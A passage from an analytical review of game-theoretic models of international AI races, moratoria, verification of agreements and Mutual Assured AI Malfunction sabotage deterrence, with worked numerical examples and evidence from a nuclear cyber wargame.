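Tan starts at a later point, when the race is under way and each state must decide whether to deploy. The first to do so, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize worth *V*, of which the follower receives a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The leader and follower expect

*L* = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

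*F* = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

A state prefers leading to following when *L* is greater than *F*. The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

Deploying is worth more than nothing only when *L* is greater than 0, which requires

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π).

With a cost of 1, a success probability of 0.5, no prize for the follower and a catastrophe cost of 10, the thresholds are 2 and 12. If the prize is worth between 2 and 12, a state would rather deploy first than come second, even though deploying brings an expected loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling the catastrophe cost raises the upper threshold to 22 and leaves the lower one at 2, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

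A planner who cared about both states would count the catastrophe twice and wait until the prize was worth 22. Tan proposes two ways to make the racing states wait that long. One is to make the leader liable for an extra 2*D* if its system fails, though he concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global disaster as collateral. The other is a treaty that gives the follower a share of the prize, which would have to be about 45 percent in this example. Such a treaty would face the commitment problem behind preventive war, since a state with a decisive lead could refuse to share.

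He contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first survives. Waiting is therefore worth about 0, and the cost of retaliation doesn't cancel out when the state compares striking with waiting. With the same numbers, and π now the chance that the strike disarms the rival, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 12. By this reasoning, fear of devastation deters nuclear attack but cannot deter the deployment of AGI.

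### Could both states still hold back?

That contrast depends on assuming that a waiting state's rival also waits in the nuclear case but deploys in the AGI case. Comparing *L* with *F* shows which role a state would prefer if some state is going to deploy, but not whether any state will.

Suppose the prize is worth 8, and the leader expects to lose 2 and the follower 5. If neither deploys, both get 0. A state that expects its rival to wait would lose 2 by deploying alone, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. If both try to deploy at once and each has an even chance of being first, each loses 3.5 on average. That is better than losing 5 by waiting while the rival deploys, so a mutual rush is also an equilibrium. The game has the same structure as the crisis game, and each state's choice again depends on what it expects the other to do.

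| Value of the prize | Cost of catastrophe | Deploying alone | Coming second | Waiting is better if the chance that the rival deploys is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | −4 | −5 | 89% |
| 8 | 10 | −2 | −5 | 57% |
| 10 | 10 | −1 | −5 | 33% |
| 8 | 20 | −7 | −10 | 82% |

In this extension, the size of the catastrophe does matter. It adds to the loss from deploying when the rival would have waited, though it cancels out of the gain from beating a rival that is about to deploy. Doubling the size of the catastrophe raises the threshold from 57 to 82 percent. Tan also predicts that "warning shots", disasters short of extinction, won't slow the race. But if such a disaster lowered both states' estimates of π from 0.5 to 0.3, each would keep waiting unless it thought its rival was more than 89 percent likely to deploy.

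His argument is stronger when the prize is growing. Suppose both states are sure that the prize will rise steadily past 12, the point at which deploying is worthwhile even if the rival would wait. Each state would rather deploy slightly earlier, at a small loss, than come second and lose 5. Its rival knows this and plans to deploy earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, back to a prize of 2, where leading and following are equally bad and both states expect to lose 5.

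Uncertain growth may not have this effect. If the prize is worth 8 and might either jump to just over 12 or never grow, a state that waits risks a scramble in which it loses 2.5 on average, while a state that deploys now loses 2 on average. Waiting is therefore better unless the jump is more than 80 percent likely. Waiting also gives researchers time to make the system safer. If π rose to 0.9 while the prize stayed at 8, the leader would gain 5.2 and the follower would lose only 1.

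In Tan's model, the prize changes randomly over time and safety improves with research. But he derives both thresholds from payoffs at a single moment and leaves the value of waiting to future work. The model therefore shows only that states in the suicide region will deploy if each is convinced that the other is about to.

Tan says that his conclusion differs from Abraham and colleagues' because they model the choice before a race begins, when restraint is still possible. But both models imply that the harm from a catastrophe does not affect a state's choice once it is certain that its rival will go ahead. They differ on whether a government in the middle of a race should be that certain.

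### When each state thinks it is the safer one

Tan does allow for one kind of asymmetric belief. Each side may think that its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Leading then has an additional benefit, because it prevents a more dangerous deployment. He calls this the "saviour premium" and, for a follower that gets no prize, it equals

*D*(π_self − π_rival).

Suppose each state thinks its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 percent chance. With a catastrophe cost of 10, the premium is 1, equal to the cost of deployment. The lower threshold falls from 2 to 0, so each state would rather lead than follow even if the prize were worthless. Here, the higher a state estimates the cost of catastrophe, the more eager it is to be first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run competing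 AI companies.

The two states cannot both be right. Publishing their safety work could reduce the premium for both. If a state came to believe that its rival was safer, with a 60 percent chance of success, it would not prefer leading until the prize was worth 4.

The premium makes a state less willing to wait, but waiting can still be the better choice. With a prize of 8 and the estimates above, a state should wait if it thinks its rival is less than 50 percent likely to deploy. That threshold was 57 percent when the state trusted both systems equally.

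### What rivals know about each other's progress

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report that became a journal article in 2016, presents the first well-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and the race is more dangerous when they all know each other's true positions. The opposite would be expected if the danger came from each side's fear that the other was ahead.

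Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. A larger μ makes winning depend more on capability and less on reducing safety.

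The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with the maximum enmity of 1.

| μ | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capabilities, including its own, cannot tell whether cutting corners would decide the race, so it takes moderate precautions. When teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams gamble and strong teams are more careful. A disaster is then likely only if both teams are weak, since otherwise a more careful team wins. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so any close race is dangerous, however skilled the teams are. Adding competitors usually makes things worse. With five teams and μ at 1, the risk of disaster is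 80 percent when teams know nothing, 83 percent when they know only their own capabilities, and 83 percent when capabilities are public.

Openness lowers the risk when the teams are less hostile. If *e* is 0.5 and μ is 1, the risk is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each knows both.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that this model gives victory to the higher score with certainty. They add a measure of decisiveness, *m*, and give state *i* a chance of winning of

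e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ)),

where *k* is a state's score. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88 percent chance when *m* is 10.

Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then has a larger effect on who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes the race safer. States that can see each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they are close. The second effect is larger only when the race is highly decisive. In one example with high enmity, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness, *m*, is below about 6 and riskier above it. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private information, but Emery-Xu and colleagues consider it unrealistic, since states usually have some idea of how to build a new technology.

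The historical cases illustrate the model more than they test it. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The Americans couldn't check, so they believed they were behind and raced to catch up. In 1961, they learned that they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' 4. Private information fits this part of the case well. But the United States kept building and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, when it could no longer have thought it was losing. The case also concerns the size of an arsenal rather than the model's trade-off between speed and safety.

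Both models assume that states draw their beliefs from the same prior, which leaves out the effects of states misjudging their positions. The 2013 formula can be used to illustrate these effects. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.5. A well-informed leader would choose a safety level of 0.5. If the leader thinks it is ahead by only 0.1, it still wins but chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 90 percent. If it thinks it is ahead by 0.7, it is too careful and loses to a laggard that expected it to know the true gap and took no precautions, which makes disaster certain. Correcting a mistaken belief about the gap can therefore be valuable even in a model where openness is generally harmful.

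Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest extending the model to states that are unsure what their rival believes about decisiveness. A state that thinks luck will decide the race might still cut corners if it expects its rival to do so. This would repeat the pattern in the RAND game, where the less worried state determines how fast both move.

### Uncertainty and a moratorium

A state can also respond to a dangerous race by stopping. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. In its model, each of two states either pauses, which makes its system completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and catastrophe imposes a loss of *C* on everyone.

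Suppose the states are equally capable and losing is worth nothing. If states are fairly certain what it takes to build superintelligence, a state that races against a paused rival has an 82 percent chance of winning. The formulas in the article's appendix then give two thresholds for *C*. Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

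That last result is impossible in the RAND model, where a state always answers acceleration with acceleration. Abraham and colleagues impose the full cost *c* if either state accelerates, so a state can't reduce the danger by pausing alone. In the moratorium model, it can, because a paused state may still win, and its system will then be safe. The cost of catastrophe therefore doesn't cancel completely when a state compares pausing with accelerating.

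This changes what happens when the states disagree. If one state estimates *C* at 1 and the other at 5, both race, as in the extension of the RAND model. But if the second state estimates it at 10, that state pauses even though it knows its rival will race. Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs about *C* to future work, so this case is also an extension of their model.

The analysis does cover uncertainty about the technology. If states are less sure what superintelligence requires, racing against a paused rival gives only a 68 percent chance of winning, and the two thresholds drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

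They also conjecture, without calculating it, that a moratorium is easier to sustain when states don't know who is ahead. One case supports this. Suppose the gap is large enough that the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both paused or both raced. A laggard that knows its position will join a pause only if *C* is above about 3.6. If each state instead thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, mutual restraint is an equilibrium once *C* is above about 0.7, because a state that might already be ahead has less to gain from a gamble.

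Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and cite expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and new AI safety institutes. The trend is real, but it doesn't show how any government weighs catastrophe against losing to a rival, which is what *C* measures.

### An agreement with a time limit

Even if two states want a moratorium, each needs to know whether the other is keeping it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that have agreed to pause capability research, but either can secretly resume it. Monitoring may detect this in time for the other to restart its own programme, which returns both to an open race.

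In the main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret advance 3.2. A country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6, so restarting is a credible response. If monitoring produces findings at a rate of *r* per month and the other country has *w* months to respond, it catches a secret advance in time with probability 1 − e^(−*rw*). Cheating doesn't pay if

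*r* ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)) / *w* = 0.383/*w*.

The follower starts six months behind. Copying from the leader gets slower as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. With a 12-month window, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Monitoring at rate *r* lowers each country's payoff by 27*r*, and cooperating raises it by 1.5, so neither will accept a rate above about 0.056. The agreement therefore needs a window of at least 6.9 months.

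The window shrinks even if both countries comply, because they keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and after that neither country will pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to month 31.8. If a country needs two months to restart its programme, the point comes earlier, at month 10.9. Gan presents these dates as illustrations because no evidence determines the payoffs.

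Inspectors look for a breach of the agreement, whereas the racing models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. examine what happens when states learn how capable their rivals are. States could therefore benefit from knowing that a rival has stopped while remaining unsure how far it had got, but an audit of data centres and training records may reveal both. Tan sees a similar problem with monitoring. It calms a race when it shows that the rival is far from deployment, but once it shows that the rival is close, the laggard may rush out an unsafe system.

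The limit also depends on how large a lead the governments believe is decisive. Between equally capable countries, an agreement can last until month 22.8 if a breakout becomes decisive only once a secret programme has made as much progress as 18 months of full-speed work would achieve at the outset. If 12 months' worth is enough, the limit is month 12.4, and if six months' worth is enough, the agreement can never start. Gan assumes that both countries hold the same belief. If their beliefs differ, the country that thinks a shorter lead is enough is harder to deter, so a government that thinks six months is enough can prevent an agreement that the other would keep for nearly two years.

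Fear of catastrophe can also weaken an agreement. Gan repeats the analysis with the much higher risks in the scenario behind the model, where an open race at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader's threat to restart the race if it catches the follower cheating is then not credible, because it would rather keep waiting. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

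### From a race to an attack

None of these models predicts a pre-emptive military attack. In Gan's game, players respond to cheating by resuming research. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that rivals may attack to stop a shift in power, but their analysis then turns to accidents. The RAND model includes great-power conflict in *c*, but treats it as an unintended by-product of haste.

For attack to be a possible outcome, a model needs an option to strike and payoffs for striking first and for being struck. A hypothetical extension of the RAND game adds these. *A* stays at 10, *B* at 2 and *c* at 1, and both states are accelerating, so each expects a payoff of 5. Either state can attack the other's project. A lone attacker is certain to develop AGI first, but war reduces each side's payoff by 6, so the attacker gets 3 and its victim gets −5. If both attack at once, neither gains a lead and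 each gets −1.

Neither state wants to attack a peaceful rival, since its payoff would be 3 from attacking and 5 from waiting. But the race has become a crisis game, because each state would rather attack than wait if it thought the chance of being attacked was above one in three.

Now suppose state 2 thinks being first is worth 16. It expects 8 from continuing the race and 9 from attacking, so it attacks preventively to stop state 1 from winning. State 1 still thinks the prize is worth 10 and sees no reason for war, but if it knows what state 2 believes, it expects an attack and strikes pre-emptively, because −1 is better than −5.

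The result depends on the low cost of war, which is only 6. A state gains by attacking a peaceful rival when half the difference between its payoffs for finishing first and second exceeds the cost of war. If secure second-strike forces raised that cost to 100, state 2 would attack only if its payoff for finishing first were more than 200 above its payoff for finishing second. A less costly way to stop the rival's project would make states more willing to act. At the original payoffs, either state would use such a method if its own cost were less than 4.

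## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects

A government can damage a rival's AI project without starting a full war. It could corrupt a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) or cut the power to a data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of such attacks could stop any state from trying to dominate the others. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals disable its AI project, and because every state expects this, none makes the bid.

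The threatened attacks range from covert sabotage to missile strikes on data centres. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds the assassination of leading researchers and, at the extreme, nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the country. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

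The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival's project succeeds because, as Tan argues, the loser of a race to AGI would have no credible second strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call this "preemption" in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, but it is preventive attack by the definitions used earlier.

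### Sabotage as a game

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates the argument. In this game, the leader can respond to an attack by the weaker state, whereas in Patell and Guest's game such an attack ends play.

1. The leader decides whether to push on with an advanced AI project or hold back.
2. The rival watches through satellites, spies and public information. It estimates the probability *q* that the project will bring dominance unless somebody stops it.
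3. The rival waits or chooses a method of sabotage.
4. If attacked, the leader accepts the damage or retaliates.

The rival loses 100 if the leader achieves dominance and 200 if the leader retaliates. Suppose a method stops the project with probability *s*, costs *k* to carry out and provokes retaliation with probability *e*. It is worth using if

100*sq* > *k* + 200*e*.

| Method | Chance of stopping the project (*s*) | Direct cost (*k*) | Chance of retaliation (*e*) | Expected total cost | Rival's best choice when *q* is |
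|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting a training run | 10% | 1 | 1% | 3 | 30–45% |
| Covert physical sabotage | 30% | 2 | 5% | 12 | 45–80% |
| Missile strikes | 90% | 10 | 25% | 60 | above 80% |

The rival does nothing when *q* is below 30 percent. As its estimate rises, it escalates from weak, low-risk methods to strong, dangerous ones. Delaney likewise expects China's willingness to escalate to depend on how convinced it is of the danger.

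Suppose finishing the project is worth 50 to the leader. An attack has probability *s* of stopping the project and does damage *D* on top of any loss of the project. If the leader expects an attack, continuing is worth 50(1 − *s*) − *D*. When the expected attack is a corrupted training run, with *s* at 0.1 and *D* at 2, continuing is worth 43, so the leader carries on. When it is a missile strike, with *s* at 0.9 and *D* at 50, continuing is worth −45, so the leader holds back.

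These numbers show a weakness in MAIM. The rival would readily make weaker attacks, but these would not deter the leader. It would make the one attack strong enough to deter the leader only if it were nearly convinced that disaster was coming.

The threat can keep the peace only if several conditions hold at once. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a checklist drawn from deterrence theory. MIRI favours stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

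- The rival must be able to see the leader's progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible methods, and leaves open whether monitoring a nearby power grid could reveal a training run.
- Both states must understand what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.
- Sabotage has to work. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy, and MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached.
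- Escalation has to stay limited. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

The first condition may depend on the others. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state that can't see whether its rival has crossed a line can't credibly threaten to punish it for doing so. The state would have to threaten something else, such as assets unconnected with dangerous AI, which is closer to blackmail.

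### When the strike comes as a surprise

Suppose the leader thinks its project has a 10 percent chance of bringing dominance, the rival puts the chance at 85 percent, and each assumes the other shares its estimate. Because the leader expects no sabotage of any kind, the threat does not deter it, and the rival attacks the project with missiles without first trying milder sabotage.

The rival also underestimates the chance of retaliation. It put the chance at 25 percent because it assumed that the leader knew it was making a bid for dominance and might accept being stopped. But the leader believes it was building a commercial product, so it sees the strike as an unprovoked attack on its territory. If that doubles the chance of retaliation, the rival's expected loss from the strike is 110, and the strike could prevent a loss of at most 90, so a rival that understood the leader's view would not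 have launched the missiles.

If the estimates are reversed, the leader expects a missile attack and holds back, even though the rival would not have attacked. If the leader then learns that the rival is sceptical, it goes ahead. Delaney thinks that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. In this game, such doubts make China less likely to attack but also leave it with no deterrent.

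A smaller disagreement is easier to survive. If the rival's estimate is 35 percent, the leader's first sign of trouble is a failed training run, which leaves the leader time to reconsider. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that when other communication fails, early sabotage itself shows that the leader has crossed a line. They also say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an attack. That may be true when the aim is to stop a project, but sabotage can't work as a warning if the leader mistakes it for a software fault or blames the wrong country.

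The ladder also works only if the rival's estimate rises slowly. If a spy's report raised that estimate from 25 to 85 percent overnight, the rival would move straight past the first two rungs.

The two governments may also disagree about how fast recursion would be. MIRI cites the view that it could move too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If the rival's spies find conclusive evidence once every two months on average, the detection formula in Gan's model of a moratorium gives them a 95 percent chance of finding it within six months but only a 22 percent chance within two weeks. A rival that expects recursion to take two weeks can't safely wait for it to begin. If the leader expects it to take six months, it will think there is plenty of time for warnings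 and talks.

Inspections could correct these errors if they came from private information, but probably not if the two governments have different priors about where AI research leads.

### When both states use sabotage

The game so far has one leader and one saboteur, but two states with AI projects can sabotage each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models this for the United States and China, starting with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Economic growth is highest if both states cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

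Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The final extension adds cumulative risks such as misuse, proliferation, and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend). These risks could create conditions for the two states to cooperate on preventing the spread of dangerous AI.

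The result for repetition is surprising because repetition made restraint easier in the race that Abraham and colleagues modelled. An invented example shows one way the effect could reverse. Suppose each state gains 5 in a round if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gains 6 and its victim gains nothing. In a single round, each state does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does.

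If the game repeats and each round counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, lasting cooperation is worth 50. A state that sabotages now and faces mutual sabotage ever after gets only 24, so cooperation is possible. But a lone saboteur might use its head start to build a wonder weapon, after which its victim can't punish it and it gains 10 in every later round. If the chance of getting the weapon is above 36 percent, sabotage is the better choice. Once that chance passes one half, the incentive to sabotage grows the more a state cares about the future.

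Shared risk has the opposite effect. If any sabotage set off a scramble that reduced both states' payoffs by more than 1, a lone saboteur in the single-round game would receive less than 5, and mutual restraint would become an equilibrium. Mutual sabotage would also remain an equilibrium, so the states would still need some reason to trust each other.

### How likely is the arrangement to work?

Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave as MAIM describes from the recommendation that they should. The prediction requires three things to happen. First, China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which Delaney considers about 70 percent likely. Second, if China expects this, it carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent). Third, the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).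 Multiplying these estimates gives the prediction about a 25 percent chance of being correct.

The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China's attacks succeed in causing a delay but the United States refuses to back down. That outcome includes the wars that MAIM is supposed to prevent, and it is not much less likely than success. In one scenario Delaney mentions, Washington wrongly assumes China is bluffing because many of its earlier "final warnings" came to nothing.

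Whether states should want MAIM depends on how bad they consider a nuclear war compared with an uncontrolled race. Delaney advises governments that do want it to build data centres far from cities and military bases, and to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker cybersecurity leaves rivals a step on the ladder below a missile strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. In the table, a rival without the first two methods does nothing until *q* reaches 67 percent, and then its first move is a missile strike.

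An existing war would remove much of the restraint. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a Taiwan Strait crisis more likely to turn into war, and Delaney observes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. If the two states were already at war and the rival expected no additional harm from retaliation, missiles would be its best choice whenever *q* was above 13 percent.

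### Objections and replies

Some of the strongest criticism comes from RAND. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates objections he first made with his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. He says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also says that intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to start one. In his view, each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

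Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are easy to damage today. The largest data centres give off too much heat to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. Part of this disagreement is about the target. Stopping the one project closest to superintelligence might require attacks on a few sites, while holding back a whole country's AI industry would require hundreds. This difference could disappear if developers learned to spread a single training run across many sites.

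They also argue that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt frightened states to attack even without an announced doctrine. This is a fair point about the source of the danger, but it doesn't show that announcing the threat helps. A public doctrine could persuade a hesitant government that attacking a data centre is normal.

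Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about the missing trigger by arguing that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested exactly where that threshold lies. Delaney makes a similar argument about Russian aircraft near NATO territory.

A vague threat deters best when the punishment is enormous, which weakens the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A state that would gain 50 from a cyberattack and lose 1,000 in a nuclear reply should hold back if it puts the chance of that reply above 5 percent. In the sabotage game, the leader gets 50 if nobody attacks its project and −45 if missiles hit it, so it holds back only if it thinks a strike is more than 53 percent likely. A leader that is unsure what would trigger a strike may therefore continue its project.

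Wildeford and Delaney describe how a leader could exploit this by "salami slicing", or advancing in steps too small to provoke a response. Laboratories already use AI to help with research, and MIRI expects this help to increase smoothly, so there may be no clear moment when assistance becomes full automation. MIRI would move the trigger to something easier to see, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres, which would give a state more time to act. But a new data centre is weak evidence of a bid for dominance, and at a *q* of 20 percent no attack in the table is worthwhile. States would need to agree on an early line, so that crossing it would be evidence of the leader's intentions.

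RAND's most damaging objection is that the threat may give the leader little reason to stop, because it loses its project whether it gives the project up or the enemy destroys it. In the game, this means setting *D* to zero. Even if missiles worked 90 percent of the time, pushing on would be worth 5 and holding back would be worth 0. MIRI concludes that if sabotage can only delay a project, the rival would have to threaten wider punishment, which carries a greater risk of war.

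Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against a state determined to continue. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its aims. The first point fits the game well. If protection cost the leader 10 and missiles still worked 90 percent of the time, continuing would be worth −5. The second is less convincing when the states disagree about AI, because a government that saw its project as commercial would also protect it and resent demands to stop.

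Unlike MAIM's supporters, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, through many small advances, so that no single moment gives one state an overwhelming advantage. In his reading, Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual. If both governments agree with him, *q* stays low and neither attacks. He concedes that leaders who expected a sudden leap might still be tempted to attack.

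### Surviving the race instead of stopping it

Mazarr proposes replacing the threat of sabotage with a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also improve its intelligence about the other's programmes, avoid falling far behind, and, above all, make its society and AI infrastructure harder to disrupt. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, not on a constant threat to strike first.

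Frelinger and Mueller draw a similar lesson from the Cold War in their AGI Rideout strategy. Its two main parts are for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons as rivals' capabilities change. Unlike MAIM, the strategy doesn't try to restrict progress towards AGI, and it is meant to keep options open however the technology develops.

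In the sabotage game, resilience lowers *s*. If dispersed and hardened facilities reduce missiles' chance of stopping the project from 90 to 50 percent, a strike cuts the rival's expected loss by at most 50 but causes it a loss of 60. Striking is then never worthwhile, even for a rival that is certain of the danger. Resilience has an advantage over MAIM when governments disagree, because this result doesn't depend on their having similar estimates of *q*.

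Countermeasures lower what a state would lose if its rival got ahead. If they reduced that loss from 100 to 50, even missiles that worked 90 percent of the time would save at most 45, less than the 60 they cost.

Both effects take time to build. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that racing in secret at heavily hardened sites would cause panic, and want states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. As in preventive wars generally, a rival that watched the leader disperse its data centres might conclude that this was its last chance to attack them.

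If only the United States adopted the strategy, resilience would make American projects harder to sabotage and countermeasures would reduce the threat from Chinese AI, but neither would reduce the threat that American AI poses to China. China would face a leader that it could no longer stop and had no new defence against. It would be less able to attack American data centres, but it would have more reason to look for another way to strike before it was too late.

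## Wargames, surveys and simulations that test the models

No nuclear power has ever tried to disarm another, so there are no real attempts to check the models against. Researchers have instead put people, and more recently language models, into invented crises. Several of these experiments vary the beliefs on which the equilibria described so far depend, although none was designed around those equilibria.

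### Teams with a way into the enemy's nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the closest test, a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and the briefing warned that it might use them first. Teams chose from a list of 16 actions and explained their plans in writing.

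The organisers randomly varied whether each team held an "exploit", a cyberattack that would probably cut the neighbour off from its nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They also randomly varied whether the team learned from intelligence reports that the neighbour held the same exploit against it. Some teams were in both positions, some in only one and some in neither.

In the surprise-attack game, either condition could make striking first more attractive, because an exploit reduces what a state loses by attacking and a vulnerability increases what it loses by waiting. If fear is the main cause of pre-emption, the teams with a vulnerability and no exploit should have been the most willing to use nuclear weapons.

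| Team's position | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent of teams did, about ten at most, and all of them held an exploit. With so few cases, the gap between 21 and 11 percent could easily be chance, but chance is much less likely to explain why every team that used nuclear weapons held an exploit.

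Vulnerability seems to have made players more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Among those with a vulnerability and no exploit, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it led to greater nuclear restraint. No team's plan linked nuclear use to fear for its own command network.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, but it is weaker than it looks because the neighbour's cyberattack would have stopped a team's weapons from firing, which threatened the team's first strike as much as its retaliation. One player explained the decision not to use nuclear weapons by saying "we didn't think we'd be able to".

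In the earlier example, vulnerability halved the threshold for striking, from 0.75 to 0.375, only because it made being struck first worse. If the same vulnerability also weakens the state's own strike, so that its loss rises from 30 to 60 when it strikes first and from 40 to 70 when both sides strike at once, the threshold returns to 0.75. An AI system that found the state's launchers would not weaken its strike in this way, because a launcher that the enemy has found can still fire first. The restraint that Schneider and colleagues observed may therefore not carry over to AI systems that track launchers.

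Pre-emption did appear in a milder form. Some teams that had both an exploit and a vulnerability gave the vulnerability as their reason for using the exploit. One wrote that it had to assume its own command network was compromised, and would attack the neighbour's network to buy time. In the first scenario, 45 percent of the teams that weren't vulnerable had used the exploit, and vulnerable teams had used it about half as often. Fear of a similar attack restrained some teams while the crisis was mild, but not once it was severe. Fearon also expected the main danger to come in an intense crisis.

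Vulnerable teams also tried to make sure their weapons would fire. Many let lower-level commanders launch without orders, or handed the decision to an automated system. This behavior matches Horowitz's prediction that states doubting their second-strike capability will adopt riskier automation.

One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against any successful attack on the command network. Players with a cyber exploit often described such an attack as one of their less escalatory options. If that team had faced these players, an attack they considered mild could have started a nuclear war that neither side wanted.

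### Confidence without evidence

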